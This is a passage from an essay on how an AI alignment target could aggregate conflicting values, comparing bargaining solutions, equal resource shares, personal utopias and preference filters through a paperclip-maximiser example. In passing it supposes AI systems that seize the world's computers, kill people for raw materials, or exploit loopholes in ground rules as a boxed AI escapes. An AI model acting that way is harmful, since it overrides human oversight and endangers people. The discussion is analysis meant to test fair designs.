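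Nash showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions. First, the units of utility make no difference to the outcome. Second, nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Third, agents in identical positions get the same. Fourth, removing options that the group would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome. This last condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) warn in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that it isn't the condition of that name in Arrow's theorem.

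### Products instead of sums

Some writers prefer the product even when nobody is bargaining. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups Nash bargaining with other techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average, or equivalently the average of a logarithm. The geometric average of 1 and 100 is 10, whereas the ordinary average is 50.5. Doubling one agent's gain raises the geometric average as much as doubling another's, however large either gain was, so the maximiser gets no advantage from having bigger numbers. An outcome that leaves anybody with no gain has a product of zero.

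Garrabrant's case for the product begins with two kinds of utility monster. Cookie Monster gets a "bazillion" utility from every cookie, so a rule that maximises the sum would give him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility never rises above a bazillionth. A rule that helps whoever is worst off would give nearly everything to Oscar, because he would always be the worst off. Both monsters result from the choice of utility scale, and rescaling would make either one harmless.

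If we know where each person's zero is, we can choose scales on which the two rules both select the Nash solution and everybody ends up with the same utility. In the example, dividing each satiable person's utility by 0.984 and the maximiser's by 62.6 gives all ten agents a utility of 1 at the Nash division. No division has a total above 10 or leaves the worst-off agent with more than 1.

This is an elegant way to avoid choosing between adding utilities and protecting the worst off, though it will not persuade somebody who thinks only one of those aims is right. It also shows that the bargain does contain an exchange rate, but one that results from the bargain and doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The maximiser's unit counts for 1/62.6, compared with 1/100 under range normalisation.

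Bargaining handles extreme preferences better than variance normalisation does. If the tenth agent wanted all 100 units or nothing, the Nash solution would be a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of giving it the whole stock, which would otherwise be divided among the others. Bob, who cares about only one option, could outvote 8 billion people after variance normalisation, but bargaining would give him at most about a one-in-8-billion chance of getting that option.

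The result is less reassuring when the maximiser could gain far more resources. The project discussed earlier has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a trillion units and otherwise leaves nothing for anyone. Maximising the plain sum would mean choosing it outright. In a group of ten, the Nash solution would choose it with a probability of 4.5%, approaching 10% as the prize grows. One maximiser among 8 billion people could secure only a tiny chance of such a gamble, but in the group of ten, the other nine would face a serious risk of losing everything for the maximiser's sake.

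Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related objection. They apply the Nash solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, treating the theories as bargainers and giving more weight to the more probable ones. In one case, James can't decide whether poverty or animal welfare is the better cause for his charitable budget. If each theory values every pound equally, splitting the money is optimal under the Nash solution, but so is tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole budget. Many people in James's position want to split the money, and few of them would be happy to toss a coin instead.

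A group that follows the Nash solution also breaks the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It may regard two options as equally good and yet prefer a coin toss between them to either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is a worse approach to moral uncertainty than at least one method based on expected value, though they don't think the comparison is clear-cut. Preferring the coin toss seems easier to defend when the bargainers are people rather than theories, because the toss gives each person a fair chance of getting their way.

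### Equal fractions of what each could have

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. They first find the most each agent could get if the others got only what the disagreement point gives them. They then choose the best outcome at which all agents receive the same fraction of their own maximum gain over the disagreement point.

In the example, each satiable person's maximum utility is almost exactly 1 and the maximiser's is 100. All ten get the same fraction of their maximum utility when 1−e^(−x) = y/100. Each satiable person then gets 1.8 units and the maximiser gets about 84, so all ten have 84% of their maximum. The Nash solution gives the nine satiable people 98% and the maximiser 63%.

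The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't depend on the units of utility either, so it and the Nash solution disagree about fairness. The maximiser does worse under the Nash solution because it is harder to satisfy, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution compensates it for this. Among the ten agents, nine people each lose another 15% of their maximum to bring the maximiser up to their level. This is generous to an agent that wants paperclips, though it would seem more reasonable if the agent that was harder to satisfy were a person with a severe disability.

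Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up Nash's fourth condition. To see why someone might, suppose a new rule forbids the maximiser to hold more than 70 units. The Nash solution doesn't change, because it gives the maximiser no more than 62.6. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives the maximiser 68 units instead of 84, because the most it can get is now 70. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa defended this kind of change in 1957 on the grounds that the best outcome a bargainer can get affects what they aspire to.

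With a million units, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give each person 9.4 units and leave them less than one part in 10,000 short of their maximum. In a rich enough world, the designers' choice of solution would make little difference to satiable people.

### What people choose

Theorists usually defend one rule over another with a few handpicked cases. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, instead generated cases systematically and asked members of the public to judge them. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each of which would affect three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits, and participants picked the "best compromise". In one case, the proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

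| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum, but the third has the highest product. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, different proposals had the highest sum and the highest product in only 162 of 19,657 possible cases (about 0.8%). When the benefits could be any number from 1 to 101, this happened about 17% of the time.

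Each version of the experiment had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers to cases where the rules disagreed. When participants saw only the numbers, they chose the product's proposal 116 times and the sum's 37 times. In three other versions, Moore and colleagues added charts that showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. In these versions, participants chose the product's proposal between 145 and 165 times and the sum's between 24 and 38 times, so they favoured the product even with the chart designed to show the sum.

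The charts also seem to have helped people understand the task. When both rules recommended the same proposal, participants chose it 56 times out of 132 without a chart and at least 85 times with one. The product also did better than a rule that helps the worst-off group and than sums with an inequality penalty of any size.

Moore and colleagues ran the same test on language models. GPT-4's choices favored the product even more strongly than people's did. But when both rules selected the same proposal and the benefits were 1, 51 or 101, GPT-4 mostly did no better than chance at choosing it, so something other than the product may explain its choices.

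The human results are good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence that people multiply utilities. Maximising the product of three amounts is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so a participant who thought the second $50 mattered less than the first could have chosen the third proposal by adding utilities. All the participants were adults in the United States, and none of the cases included an agent like the maximiser. The people who liked $51 for everyone might not have liked a bargain that gave one party 62.6 units and each of the others 4.15.

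### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a bargain of this kind between humans and super-beneficiaries, digital minds that get far more well-being from resources than humans do. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to the digital minds, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. The compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything for someone who wants the highest total well-being. They think it may also be more than 90% as good for ordinary humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much richer.

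The Nash solution for a million units gives the nine people 0.012% of the stock between them, which is almost the same division. Shulman and Bostrom don't derive their figures from a bargaining rule, though. They argue that each side should be willing to trade its chance of getting everything for a better chance of the compromise, because this would protect against moral error, respect the fact that people disagree about morality, and reduce conflict.

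*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* doesn't explain where the 90% comes from, according to the critique *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. Presumably extra resources do little for people who already live very well. But Bostrom had earlier suggested, in *Astronomical Waste*, that advanced technology might give humans new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high levels of well-being. The critique doesn't call this a contradiction, since Bostrom is tentative in both places.

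The objection matters because the figure depends on how people's utility grows with resources. For a person like the nine, a ten-thousandth of a large enough stock is worth practically as much as the whole. For someone with logarithmic utility in stars, a ten-thousandth of 10^20 stars is worth 80% as much as the whole. If better technology made human well-being linear in resources, humans would become maximisers too, and a ten-thousandth of the stock would be worth only a ten-thousandth as much as the whole.

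The critique also questions whether equal treatment would require humans to accept as little as digital minds do. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that other citizens can't claim, and few people consider this unfair. A government could similarly give humans a larger basic income because they need more to survive. If this is fair too, humans might be able to claim enough to live on without relying on a bargain.

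Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping the agreement once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the arrangement. This raises an ethical question, since we would probably object to engineering human children to accept a bargain we had made for them. They also point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as white rhinos and the British royal family.

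### When trade succeeds

The ten agents have been dividing a single kind of resource, which makes bargaining hard because each unit one agent gains is a unit another loses. Forethought describes more promising cases, in which people with different values want different things. They may differ in how much they care about getting resources near home or getting them soon, and in how much risk they will accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

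Differences like these can make a maximiser very easy to trade with. Suppose only 10 of the 100 units are near Earth, every agent owns one near unit and nine distant ones, and the nine people have no use for distant units. The maximiser can divide its near unit equally among the nine people in exchange for all 81 of their distant units. Everyone gains, because the trade raises each person's utility from 0.63 to 0.67 and the maximiser's holdings from 10 units to 90.

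Trade can also help when two groups want to use the same resources. Forethought gives the example of people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom. Each group would have only half the resources if they divided them, but might get nearly all of what it wanted if they created a society of beings who were both blissful and wise.

Such bargains are easier when several questions are open at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly split between two moral theories. One cares mostly about the money going to extinction risk, and the other cares mostly about not killing. Here are the values that the two theories give to each combination:

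| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin both times, and the average result is worth 0 to each theory. If they bargain over both decisions together, each concedes the question where it has less at stake, and each gets 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this as a defect, because no one can consider every decision at once, and the answer shouldn't depend on how we divide them up. Choosing an alignment target comes closer than most choices to settling every decision at once, so the defect matters less there.

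Maximisers are hard to combine with each other. Suppose one of the nine people wanted only staples, with no limit, and the tenth agent still wanted only paperclips. The Nash solution would give each of these two 35.6 units and each of the other eight people 3.6. Both would fall far short of what they wanted, and no trade could help unless something counted as both a staple and a paperclip. For this reason, Forethought expects small gains from trade between linear views.

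People whose views sound similar may also be poor trading partners. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie could probably make a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob.

The timing of a bargain matters too. Some people have both wants that are soon satisfied with more resources and wants that they would keep spending on forever. If they bargained today, they might be content with a good income and secure comforts. Once they had these, only their endless wants would remain, and they would bargain much more like the maximiser. A fair bargain might therefore have to give them far more resources if it were made later.

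Threats can undo the benefits of bargaining. Forethought describes a case in which Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could promise to mistreat animals unless Bob handed over resources for a purpose he considered worthless. Whether or not he gave in, Bob would probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. People with scruples could lose most of what they had to such threats, even if nobody carried them out. If people did carry them out, they could use a small fraction of the world's resources to create enough suffering to outweigh most of the good, at least on views that give more weight to bad things. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats in depth, and doubts whether everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented them.

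### If the talks fail

A threat works by making the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, worse for somebody else. The Nash solution is so sensitive to this point that the ten agents can get almost any division by changing it.

| If the talks fail | Each satiable person gets by bargaining | The maximiser gets by bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has anything | 4.15 | 62.6 |
| Everyone has a tenth of the stock | 10 | 10 |
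| The nine people share the stock | 11.1 | 0 |
| The maximiser has the stock | 0 | 100 |

In the last three rows, the agents keep what they would have had without an agreement. They have only one kind of resource and have already divided all of it, so nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The disagreement point now plays the role that the choice of unit played under the plain sum, since the designers can choose it to give the maximiser anything from nothing to the whole stock.

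One way to choose the disagreement point is to predict what would really happen without an agreement. This gives the agents a reason to keep to the bargain, but it rewards whoever would win a fight. Shulman and Bostrom say that an approach based on bargaining power comes "perilously close" to the principle that might makes right. It also gives no guidance to those who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their bargaining power. A helpless animal has little to bargain with, while a maximiser that controlled the world's computers could demand nearly everything.

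The other way is to imagine a fair starting point, such as equal shares. This protects the weak, but most of the fairness comes from the starting point rather than the bargain. Anyone who thinks the maximiser deserves more or less than a tenth will dispute the starting point.

Assuming that everyone would get their worst possible outcome if bargaining failed is risky, though it might seem neutral. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the danger with the example of Abdullah, who is deciding which charitable project to fund and is torn between a theory that counts all sentient beings and one that counts only humans.

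| Project | Value if all sentient beings count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Neither theory recommends the experiments on rats, so it shouldn't matter whether anybody applied to do them. Suppose Abdullah gives the two theories equal weight. Without that application, the theories' worst outcomes are worth 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease has the highest product of gains over them, at 5 × 9 = 45. With it, the worst outcomes are worth −50 and 0. Eradicating the disease now has a product of 65 × 9 = 585, while giving cash has one of 60 × 10 = 600, so Abdullah should switch to cash. Adding an option that harms rats therefore reduces the influence of the theory that gives weight to their welfare.

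Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest excluding any project that is worse according to one theory and no better according to any other. This removes the rat experiments and restores the original choice. But a project that was horrible according to one theory and excellent according to the other would still count, and a person who wanted to harm others would propose that kind of project.

### A parliament with a random ruler

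In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a different kind of disagreement point as part of a model for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest. The delegates therefore act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, not knowing that the option with the most votes always wins.

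Bostrom describes a person who is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would decide most things, but the utilitarians would trade their influence over everyday life for something they cared about more. The person might live selfishly and donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the model further and favoured a vote that is actually decided by chance. They also wanted to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", in which the same minority always loses.

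Arbital adopted the parliament to settle disagreements in CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories. Each delegate bargains as if everyone would vote for their own favourite outcome, and one of those outcomes would be chosen at random, if the talks failed. The disagreement point is therefore a random dictatorship, though no draw ever takes place.

In the ten-agent example, choosing a ruler at random if bargaining fails would hardly help the maximiser. Each agent would have a one-in-ten chance of taking everything, so failure would be worth 0.1 to each satiable person and 10 to the maximiser. The Nash solution would then give each satiable person about 4.1 units and the maximiser about 63, compared with 62.6 for the maximiser when failure leaves everybody with nothing.

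The result is very different if some members want to hurt the others. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who believe, sincerely and not as a bargaining tactic, that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment possible. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless the heretics' delegates offer them something they like better than a small chance of that punishment. If the maximum is terrible enough, the heretics' delegates can do no better than offer to vote for a lesser punishment.

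To see how bad the lesser punishment could be, suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population, and a heretic values the best outcome at 1 and the maximum punishment at minus one million. A random ruler then gives the heretic an expected value of 0.99 − 10,000, or about −9,999, so the heretic's delegate would do better to accept any certain punishment less bad than that. If a clever AI could devise a worse maximum, the delegates would accept a worse compromise. Cederborg describes a compromise in which the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic to care about and torments those minds for 10^15 years. If the alternative were terrible enough, the bargain would treat the heretics as almost indifferent between this compromise and their favourite future.

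Yudkowsky accepted this objection in the Arbital note about the 1% who want to create hell for everyone else. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, a randomly chosen ruler has an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 for the other 99%, so getting nothing is slightly better for them. He added that anyone who can't reliably notice such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

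The fanatics don't get their power from wanting more than other people. We can see this by giving the tenth agent a mild taste for cruelty. It cares almost entirely about resources, but would hurt the others if it ruled. The divisions below are the Nash solutions when failure to agree means that a randomly chosen agent rules.

| What the tenth agent would do as ruler | Each satiable person | Tenth agent |
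|---|---|---|
| Take everything | 4.1 | 63 |
| Also do harm 100 times as bad as a person's best outcome is good | 1.9 | 83 |
| Also do harm 1,000 times as bad | 0 | 100 |

The tenth agent's appetite for resources is the same in every row. It gets more in some rows because the other agents have more to fear if it takes control. Excluding insatiable agents would remove this agent, but it would not remove a fanatic who needed only enough resources to carry out the punishment.

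An agent can have this advantage without being cruel. Yudkowsky's note also covers agents that would ruin things for others as a side effect of pursuing their own goals. A paperclip maximiser that ruled the world might kill everyone for raw materials. In the first row of the table, being killed counts as no worse for a person than having nothing. If people considered it 100 times as bad as their best outcome is good, the maximiser would bargain as successfully as the cruel agent in the second row.

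We can't solve the problem just by telling the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. Cederborg points out that even a narrow majority, if it voted together, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. Bostrom's random vote was meant to prevent this. Cederborg would instead keep the parliament and give each person a say over preferences about them, so that the fanatics' delegates could no longer threaten the heretics with punishment.

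## Giving each person a share and a say over what concerns them

Every method so far used one ranking or one bargain to decide what happened to the whole stock, so each agent had a reason to fight over it. The designers could instead divide the stock equally at the start and give each agent an AI that would use the agent's share as the agent wanted. The size of a share wouldn't depend on what its owner wanted, so nobody would have to measure how strongly the maximiser wanted its paperclips or guess what would happen if talks failed.

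### Ten units each

With 100 units and ten agents, everyone gets ten, which gives each of the nine satiable people a utility of 0.99995 and the maximiser a tenth of the utility it would get from the whole stock. If the designers left the maximiser out and gave its units to the others, each of the nine would gain only about 0.00003. They therefore have almost no reason to want it excluded, whereas under the plain sum they had an overwhelming one.

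Several earlier problems also disappear. The maximiser still gets ten units if we write its function as x/1000 instead of x. Nina loses nothing by having a hopeless wish for an odd number of stars. Bob, who could outvote 8 billion people after variance normalisation, gets his one favourite outcome only if it fits within his share. An agent that wants all 100 units or nothing does badly, since ten units are useless to it and the nine satiable people would refuse to gamble theirs.

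Equal shares are wasteful, though. The second half of each person's ten units adds less than 0.007 to that person's utility. Together those halves come to 45 units, which would more than quintuple the maximiser's holdings. The waste grows with the population. If 8 billion satiable people shared a trillion units equally with one maximiser, it would get 125 units, compared with 779 billion under range normalisation, so it would fare hardly better than if it were excluded.

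The designers must also fix the list of shareholders before they divide anything. If the maximiser could make nine copies of itself and claim a share for each, the ten machines would together hold 52.6 units and each person would have 5.3. Children pose a milder version of the same problem, because each child needs either a new share or part of an existing one.

### A universe for everyone

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) thinks it is probably impossible to combine everyone's values without sacrificing some people's interests, and proposes giving each person a separate simulated universe instead. A superintelligent AI would run these universes and keep adjusting each one to that person's extrapolated volition.

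A user could live as a king, a slave or a villain, surrounded by convincing characters who feel nothing. Two people could share a universe if they settled on values they both accepted. Yampolskiy would give them a "divorce" option so they could separate if the arrangement failed. Users could undo actions they regretted. If one of these AIs failed, the damage would stay inside its own universe.

Simulation suits satiable people, because a simulated palace takes far fewer resources than a real one, but it does much less for maximisers. A machine that wants physical paperclips gains nothing from simulated ones. A person who wants as many happy minds as possible needs minds that actually feel something, and each of those uses computing power. These agents would therefore still care about the size of their share, and Yampolskiy leaves open how to allocate resources between universes. The proposal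 also does not solve the danger from users with extreme preferences, who might try to sabotage other people's universes or the computers that run them.

In *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), short for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind", an AI called an Advocate represents each human and builds that person's utopia. People can pool their resources if they want to live together. The ground rules forbid unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it, and forbid anyone to use a utopia as a weapon. Any new mind must enthusiastically consent to its creation. A comment on the proposal suggests that an aligned superintelligence could impose equal budgets of computing power, so people wouldn't have to bargain over them.

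Agents given equal shares could also trade near resources for distant ones, as when the maximiser bought the other agents' distant units. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on dividing the cosmos between different kinds of values, contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern things near Earth and take few resources to satisfy. Exotic values can be pursued just as well in distant galaxies, and more galaxies would always satisfy them further.

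If each side starts with half of everything and values its preferred kind of resource 100 times as much as the other kind, trading away all of the less preferred kind nearly doubles the value each side places on its share. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions both select this trade. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that the whole cosmos might be split 1% to 99%, with each side getting 99% of what it wants. Its author puts the likelihood of something like this at about 5%, and is a little troubled that one value system would get nearly all the stars.

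The main example has only one kind of resource, so the ten agents can't make such a trade. The maximiser can therefore complain about its ten units only if an agent that is harder to satisfy should get more.

### Paying for expensive tastes

Philosophers have argued about the same question for people. In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagines a rich man drawing up a will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one is a poet who needs little, and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. If he wants them all to be equally well off, he can't leave them equal amounts. Most people would accept that the blind child should get more, but not that someone who needs champagne should get more than someone happy with beer.

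Dworkin concludes that people should be equal in resources, not in welfare. On this view, people are responsible for the resources their wants require. John Rawls had argued similarly that citizens help form their own preferences, so it is reasonable to expect them to live within a fair share.

One of Dworkin's examples closely resembles the maximiser. Charles hopes that no species will ever become extinct. He didn't set out to acquire this view, and he cares little about anything else. His community decides to build a useful dam that will wipe out a small fish called the snail darter. Charles is so disappointed that only a vast sum of public money, which he could spend on lobbying for other species, would bring his satisfaction up to the general level. Dworkin thinks equality requires that Charles have an equal vote and an equal opportunity to express his opinion before the decision, but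 not that he receive the money.

A paperclip maximiser, like Charles, has a wish about the world rather than about its own life. If Charles has no claim to extra money, it is hard to see why the maximiser should have a claim to extra galaxies.

Giving each person ten units would also pass Dworkin's "envy test", which asks whether anyone would prefer somebody else's bundle of resources to their own. To deal with handicaps, he adds an imaginary insurance market. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, people in this market know their ambitions and what these will cost, but not whether they have a handicap. They can therefore insure against blindness but not against wanting a galaxy, because anyone who wants one already knows it.

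Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, replies that some expensive tastes are bad luck. He agrees with Dworkin about Louis, who trained himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs. But Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and can't help hating cheaper hobbies such as fishing. Paul could buy a fishing rod as easily as Fred, who loves fishing, so their shares pass the envy test, yet Paul's life is much less pleasant than Fred's. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography.

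In another of Cohen's cases, a man can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, and only an expensive medicine prevents it. Cohen thinks that egalitarians would pay for the medicine even though the man doesn't lack strength or mobility, and that their reason must be the pain itself. For any disadvantage, Cohen asks whether it results from choice or bad luck.

By this standard, a paperclip maximiser has a stronger claim to compensation than Louis, because its builders chose its preferences. If the nine people compensated it until all ten agents had the same fraction of their best outcome, it would get about 84 units and each person would get 1.8, as under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Cohen isn't committed to this result, because he asks for as much equality as other values allow, and if welfare means enjoyment, a machine that feels nothing has no shortfall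 to make up.

The person who wants as many happy minds as possible is a harder case, because they may have reached this view by weighing arguments, which makes it look more like a choice than Paul's dislike of fishing. But *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight 2009) reports that Cohen later made an exception for chosen tastes that people endorse because they judge the object to be valuable. Wanting happy minds to exist because they are valuable seems to be that kind of taste.

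Cohen's argument is persuasive for Paul partly because a camera would solve his problem. Nothing would solve the maximiser's problem, and each of the other nine people would lose about 16% of their best outcome under full compensation. But they would lose almost nothing by giving up one unit each, which would leave the maximiser with 19 units instead of ten. Anyone who thinks that people with unlucky tastes deserve some help could support this smaller transfer without accepting an unlimited claim.

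### Leaving out preferences instead of people

Equal shares limit what the maximiser can take, but they don't settle what to do about people who want to hurt each other. One answer is to keep everyone in the population and ignore some of what they want.

Rawls objected to theories of justice that count the pleasure of discriminating against other people the same as innocent pleasures. Cohen agrees, and thinks that anyone who wants to equalise welfare should equalise "inoffensive welfare" instead. Harsanyi made a similar change to utilitarianism in a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), where he excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice, from the total. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help that person hurt another. A sadist remains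 a full member of the moral community, and the sadist's other preferences, such as a wish for a good dinner, count as much as anybody's.

Harsanyi's exclusion depends on motives, which can be hard to judge. The fanatics who threatened to dominate the parliamentary version of CEV might feel no malice and might punish heretics with regret, out of duty.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes a rule that avoids this difficulty. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's wellbeing, or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule applies to preferences about anyone else. The fanatics' sense of duty then makes no difference, because Steve doesn't approve of their plans for him. A reader of the post suggests a smaller example, in which five people, one of them a sadist, have to divide cake and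 spankings. Under Cederborg's rule, the AI would ignore the sadist's wish to spank anyone who objected, but could count a wish to spank someone who was willing.

The rule would also have helped against the cruel tenth agent that could bargain for all 100 units. If the AI ignored that agent's wish to hurt people, the agent would get about 63 units, the same as one that only wanted resources.

But neither filter excludes a paperclip maximiser, because it has no malice towards Steve and no preference about him. It wants matter turned into paperclips, including the matter in Steve's body. Under the plain sum, it would still get all 100 units. In the bargain with a random ruler, it would gain from the others' fear that it might kill them for raw materials. Cederborg describes giving people a say over preferences about themselves as necessary for a good target, but doesn't claim that it is enough.

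If the designers stretched the rule to cover any preference whose satisfaction would affect Steve, he could object to nearly everything the others wanted, because he can't use a unit that someone else is using. They could do the same to him. Cederborg avoids this by applying the rule to the preferences an AI adopts rather than the outcomes it brings about. Two people can both have a say over which preferences about them an AI adopts, even though they can't both control everything they care about.

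A filter that counts only personal preferences, meaning those about a person's own experiences or situation, would exclude the paperclip maximiser. Dworkin considers a version of equality of welfare that uses this filter, though he rejects equality of welfare altogether. The table compares this filter with the other two.

| Preference | Harsanyi's exclusion | Cederborg's rule | Personal preferences only |
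|---|---|---|---|
| To punish Steve out of malice | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| To punish Steve out of duty | Probably counted | Ignored | Ignored |
| For Steve to be happy | Counted | Counted | Ignored |
| To save the snail darter | Counted | Counted | Ignored |
| To turn all matter into paperclips | Counted | Counted | Ignored |
| For as many happy minds as possible to exist | Counted | Counted | Ignored |
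| To own as many galaxies as possible | Counted | Counted | Counted |

Counting only personal preferences would exclude the maximiser, but it would also ignore Charles and everyone who cares about their friends. It would still include a person who wanted to own every galaxy. All three filters depend on what a preference is about, whereas insatiability depends on how much somebody wants. Designers who worry about both cruelty and capture could combine Cederborg's rule with equal shares, since the rule would deal with the fanatics and the shares would limit the maximiser.

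### Steve and OldSteve

Cederborg thinks separate utopias would be dangerous without such a rule, and argued the point with Roko in the comments on *The ELYSIUM Proposal*. Suppose everyone's Advocate represents them perfectly and nobody can break the ground rules. Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he wants an ethical AI to have built his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's Advocate looks for a way to punish him.

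The Advocate creates OldSteve, a person Steve might have become in other circumstances and whom Steve regards as a version of himself. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he enthusiastically consents to being created. He suffers horribly because of how his mind works, though nobody tortures him. The Advocate can make a great many OldSteves without breaking any rule.

Roko replied that this would matter only if Advocates were far more powerful than the AIs that checked for aggression. Cederborg answered that the example already assumes perfect enforcement, and the problem is that the rules permit OldSteve. The designers could forbid this trick, but a cleverer Advocate would find loopholes no human could foresee. Cederborg compares this to building an AI that wants to escape from a box and then relying on the box to hold it.

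Roko thought distance should help, since people rarely pursue a vendetta against somebody on another continent. A "cosmic block" could go further and keep Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Roko conceded that Bob might still create and mistreat somebody similar to Steve, and saw no clear line between cruelty and a hard life that someone has agreed to. Informed consent, together with a check on how much of a mind's existence is miserable, might be the best available test.

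Cederborg objected that the block would require enormous changes to people's memories. Bob would have to forget Steve and every conversation about him, and Steve's influence on their mutual friends might still reveal that he exists. An AI would then have to extrapolate Bob's volition from a badly damaged memory. Even with these changes, the Advocate would still want to find heretics.

Roko also suggested a way for people to object to what happens in each other's utopias. Anyone could stop a computation by giving up as many resources as it used, and the system would destroy both amounts. Since both sides would lose resources, they would have good reason to negotiate.

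This would be disastrous for the maximiser. The danger here comes from the satiable people, who lose little by destroying things. If the other nine found paperclips distasteful, each could burn 1.1 units to destroy all ten of the maximiser's, and their own utility would fall only from 0.99995 to 0.99986. The maximiser has no such surplus, because each unit it burned would lower its utility by the same amount.

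Cederborg makes the same point about humans. Ten people with modest needs could wipe out the resources of nine others and keep a tenth of their own. A majority with 55% of all resources could spend 45 percentage points to cancel out everyone else's resources, then live on the remaining 10%. Roko replied that such a majority would prevent anyone from building ELYSIUM, and that the system should ban threats, as the law bans protection rackets. But Cederborg's majority doesn't need to threaten anyone, because some people would rather hurt a nonconformist than leave them alone, and they would be spending resources they had no other use for.

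Cederborg's argument seems stronger, at least against rules that list forbidden acts. But a rule about preferences also has a gap, because neither Bob's wish for an ethical AI nor a general policy of punishing heretics mentions Steve. To protect Steve, the rule would have to cover whatever the Advocate came to want to do to him, and somebody would have to define when a general policy counts as about a particular person.

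### People who care about the whole universe

Giving people separate shares works badly for anyone who minds what happens in other people's shares. Yampolskiy claims that personal universes would be better for every possible agent that doesn't want other agents to be less well served. That exception covers more than spiteful people. Someone who can't bear the thought of suffering anywhere would want to stop a neighbour from simulating a war with real victims, and owning a peaceful universe wouldn't make up for it.

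Roko admits that preferences over the whole universe are a problem, but thinks that most people care more about having "your own volcano lair". That may be true of most people, but a reader of *Stratified Utopia* points to some who see wild nature as a pit of suffering and others who would find a world managed entirely by AI a kind of torture. The author replies that people with the first view usually care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth, so a compromise is possible. But the author has no good answer for someone who cares only whether suffering exists on Earth, and adds the example of the Temple Mount, where some people would mourn if the Jewish temple were never rebuilt and others would mourn the loss of the mosque that stands there.

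Trade can't always help either. Suppose Nina hates the idea of paperclips anywhere in the universe. She could offer the maximiser some of her ten units to stop making them, but it would turn those units into more paperclips.

The person who wants as many happy minds as possible is in a better position, even though this preference also covers the whole universe, because other people's shares can contain happy minds too. If this person persuaded each of the nine satiable people to use half of their share, five units, for happy minds, each of the nine would lose less than 0.007 of utility, and happy minds would have 55 of the 100 units. A paperclip maximiser has the same right to make its case, but it would probably persuade fewer people.

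## Whether any humans are insatiable

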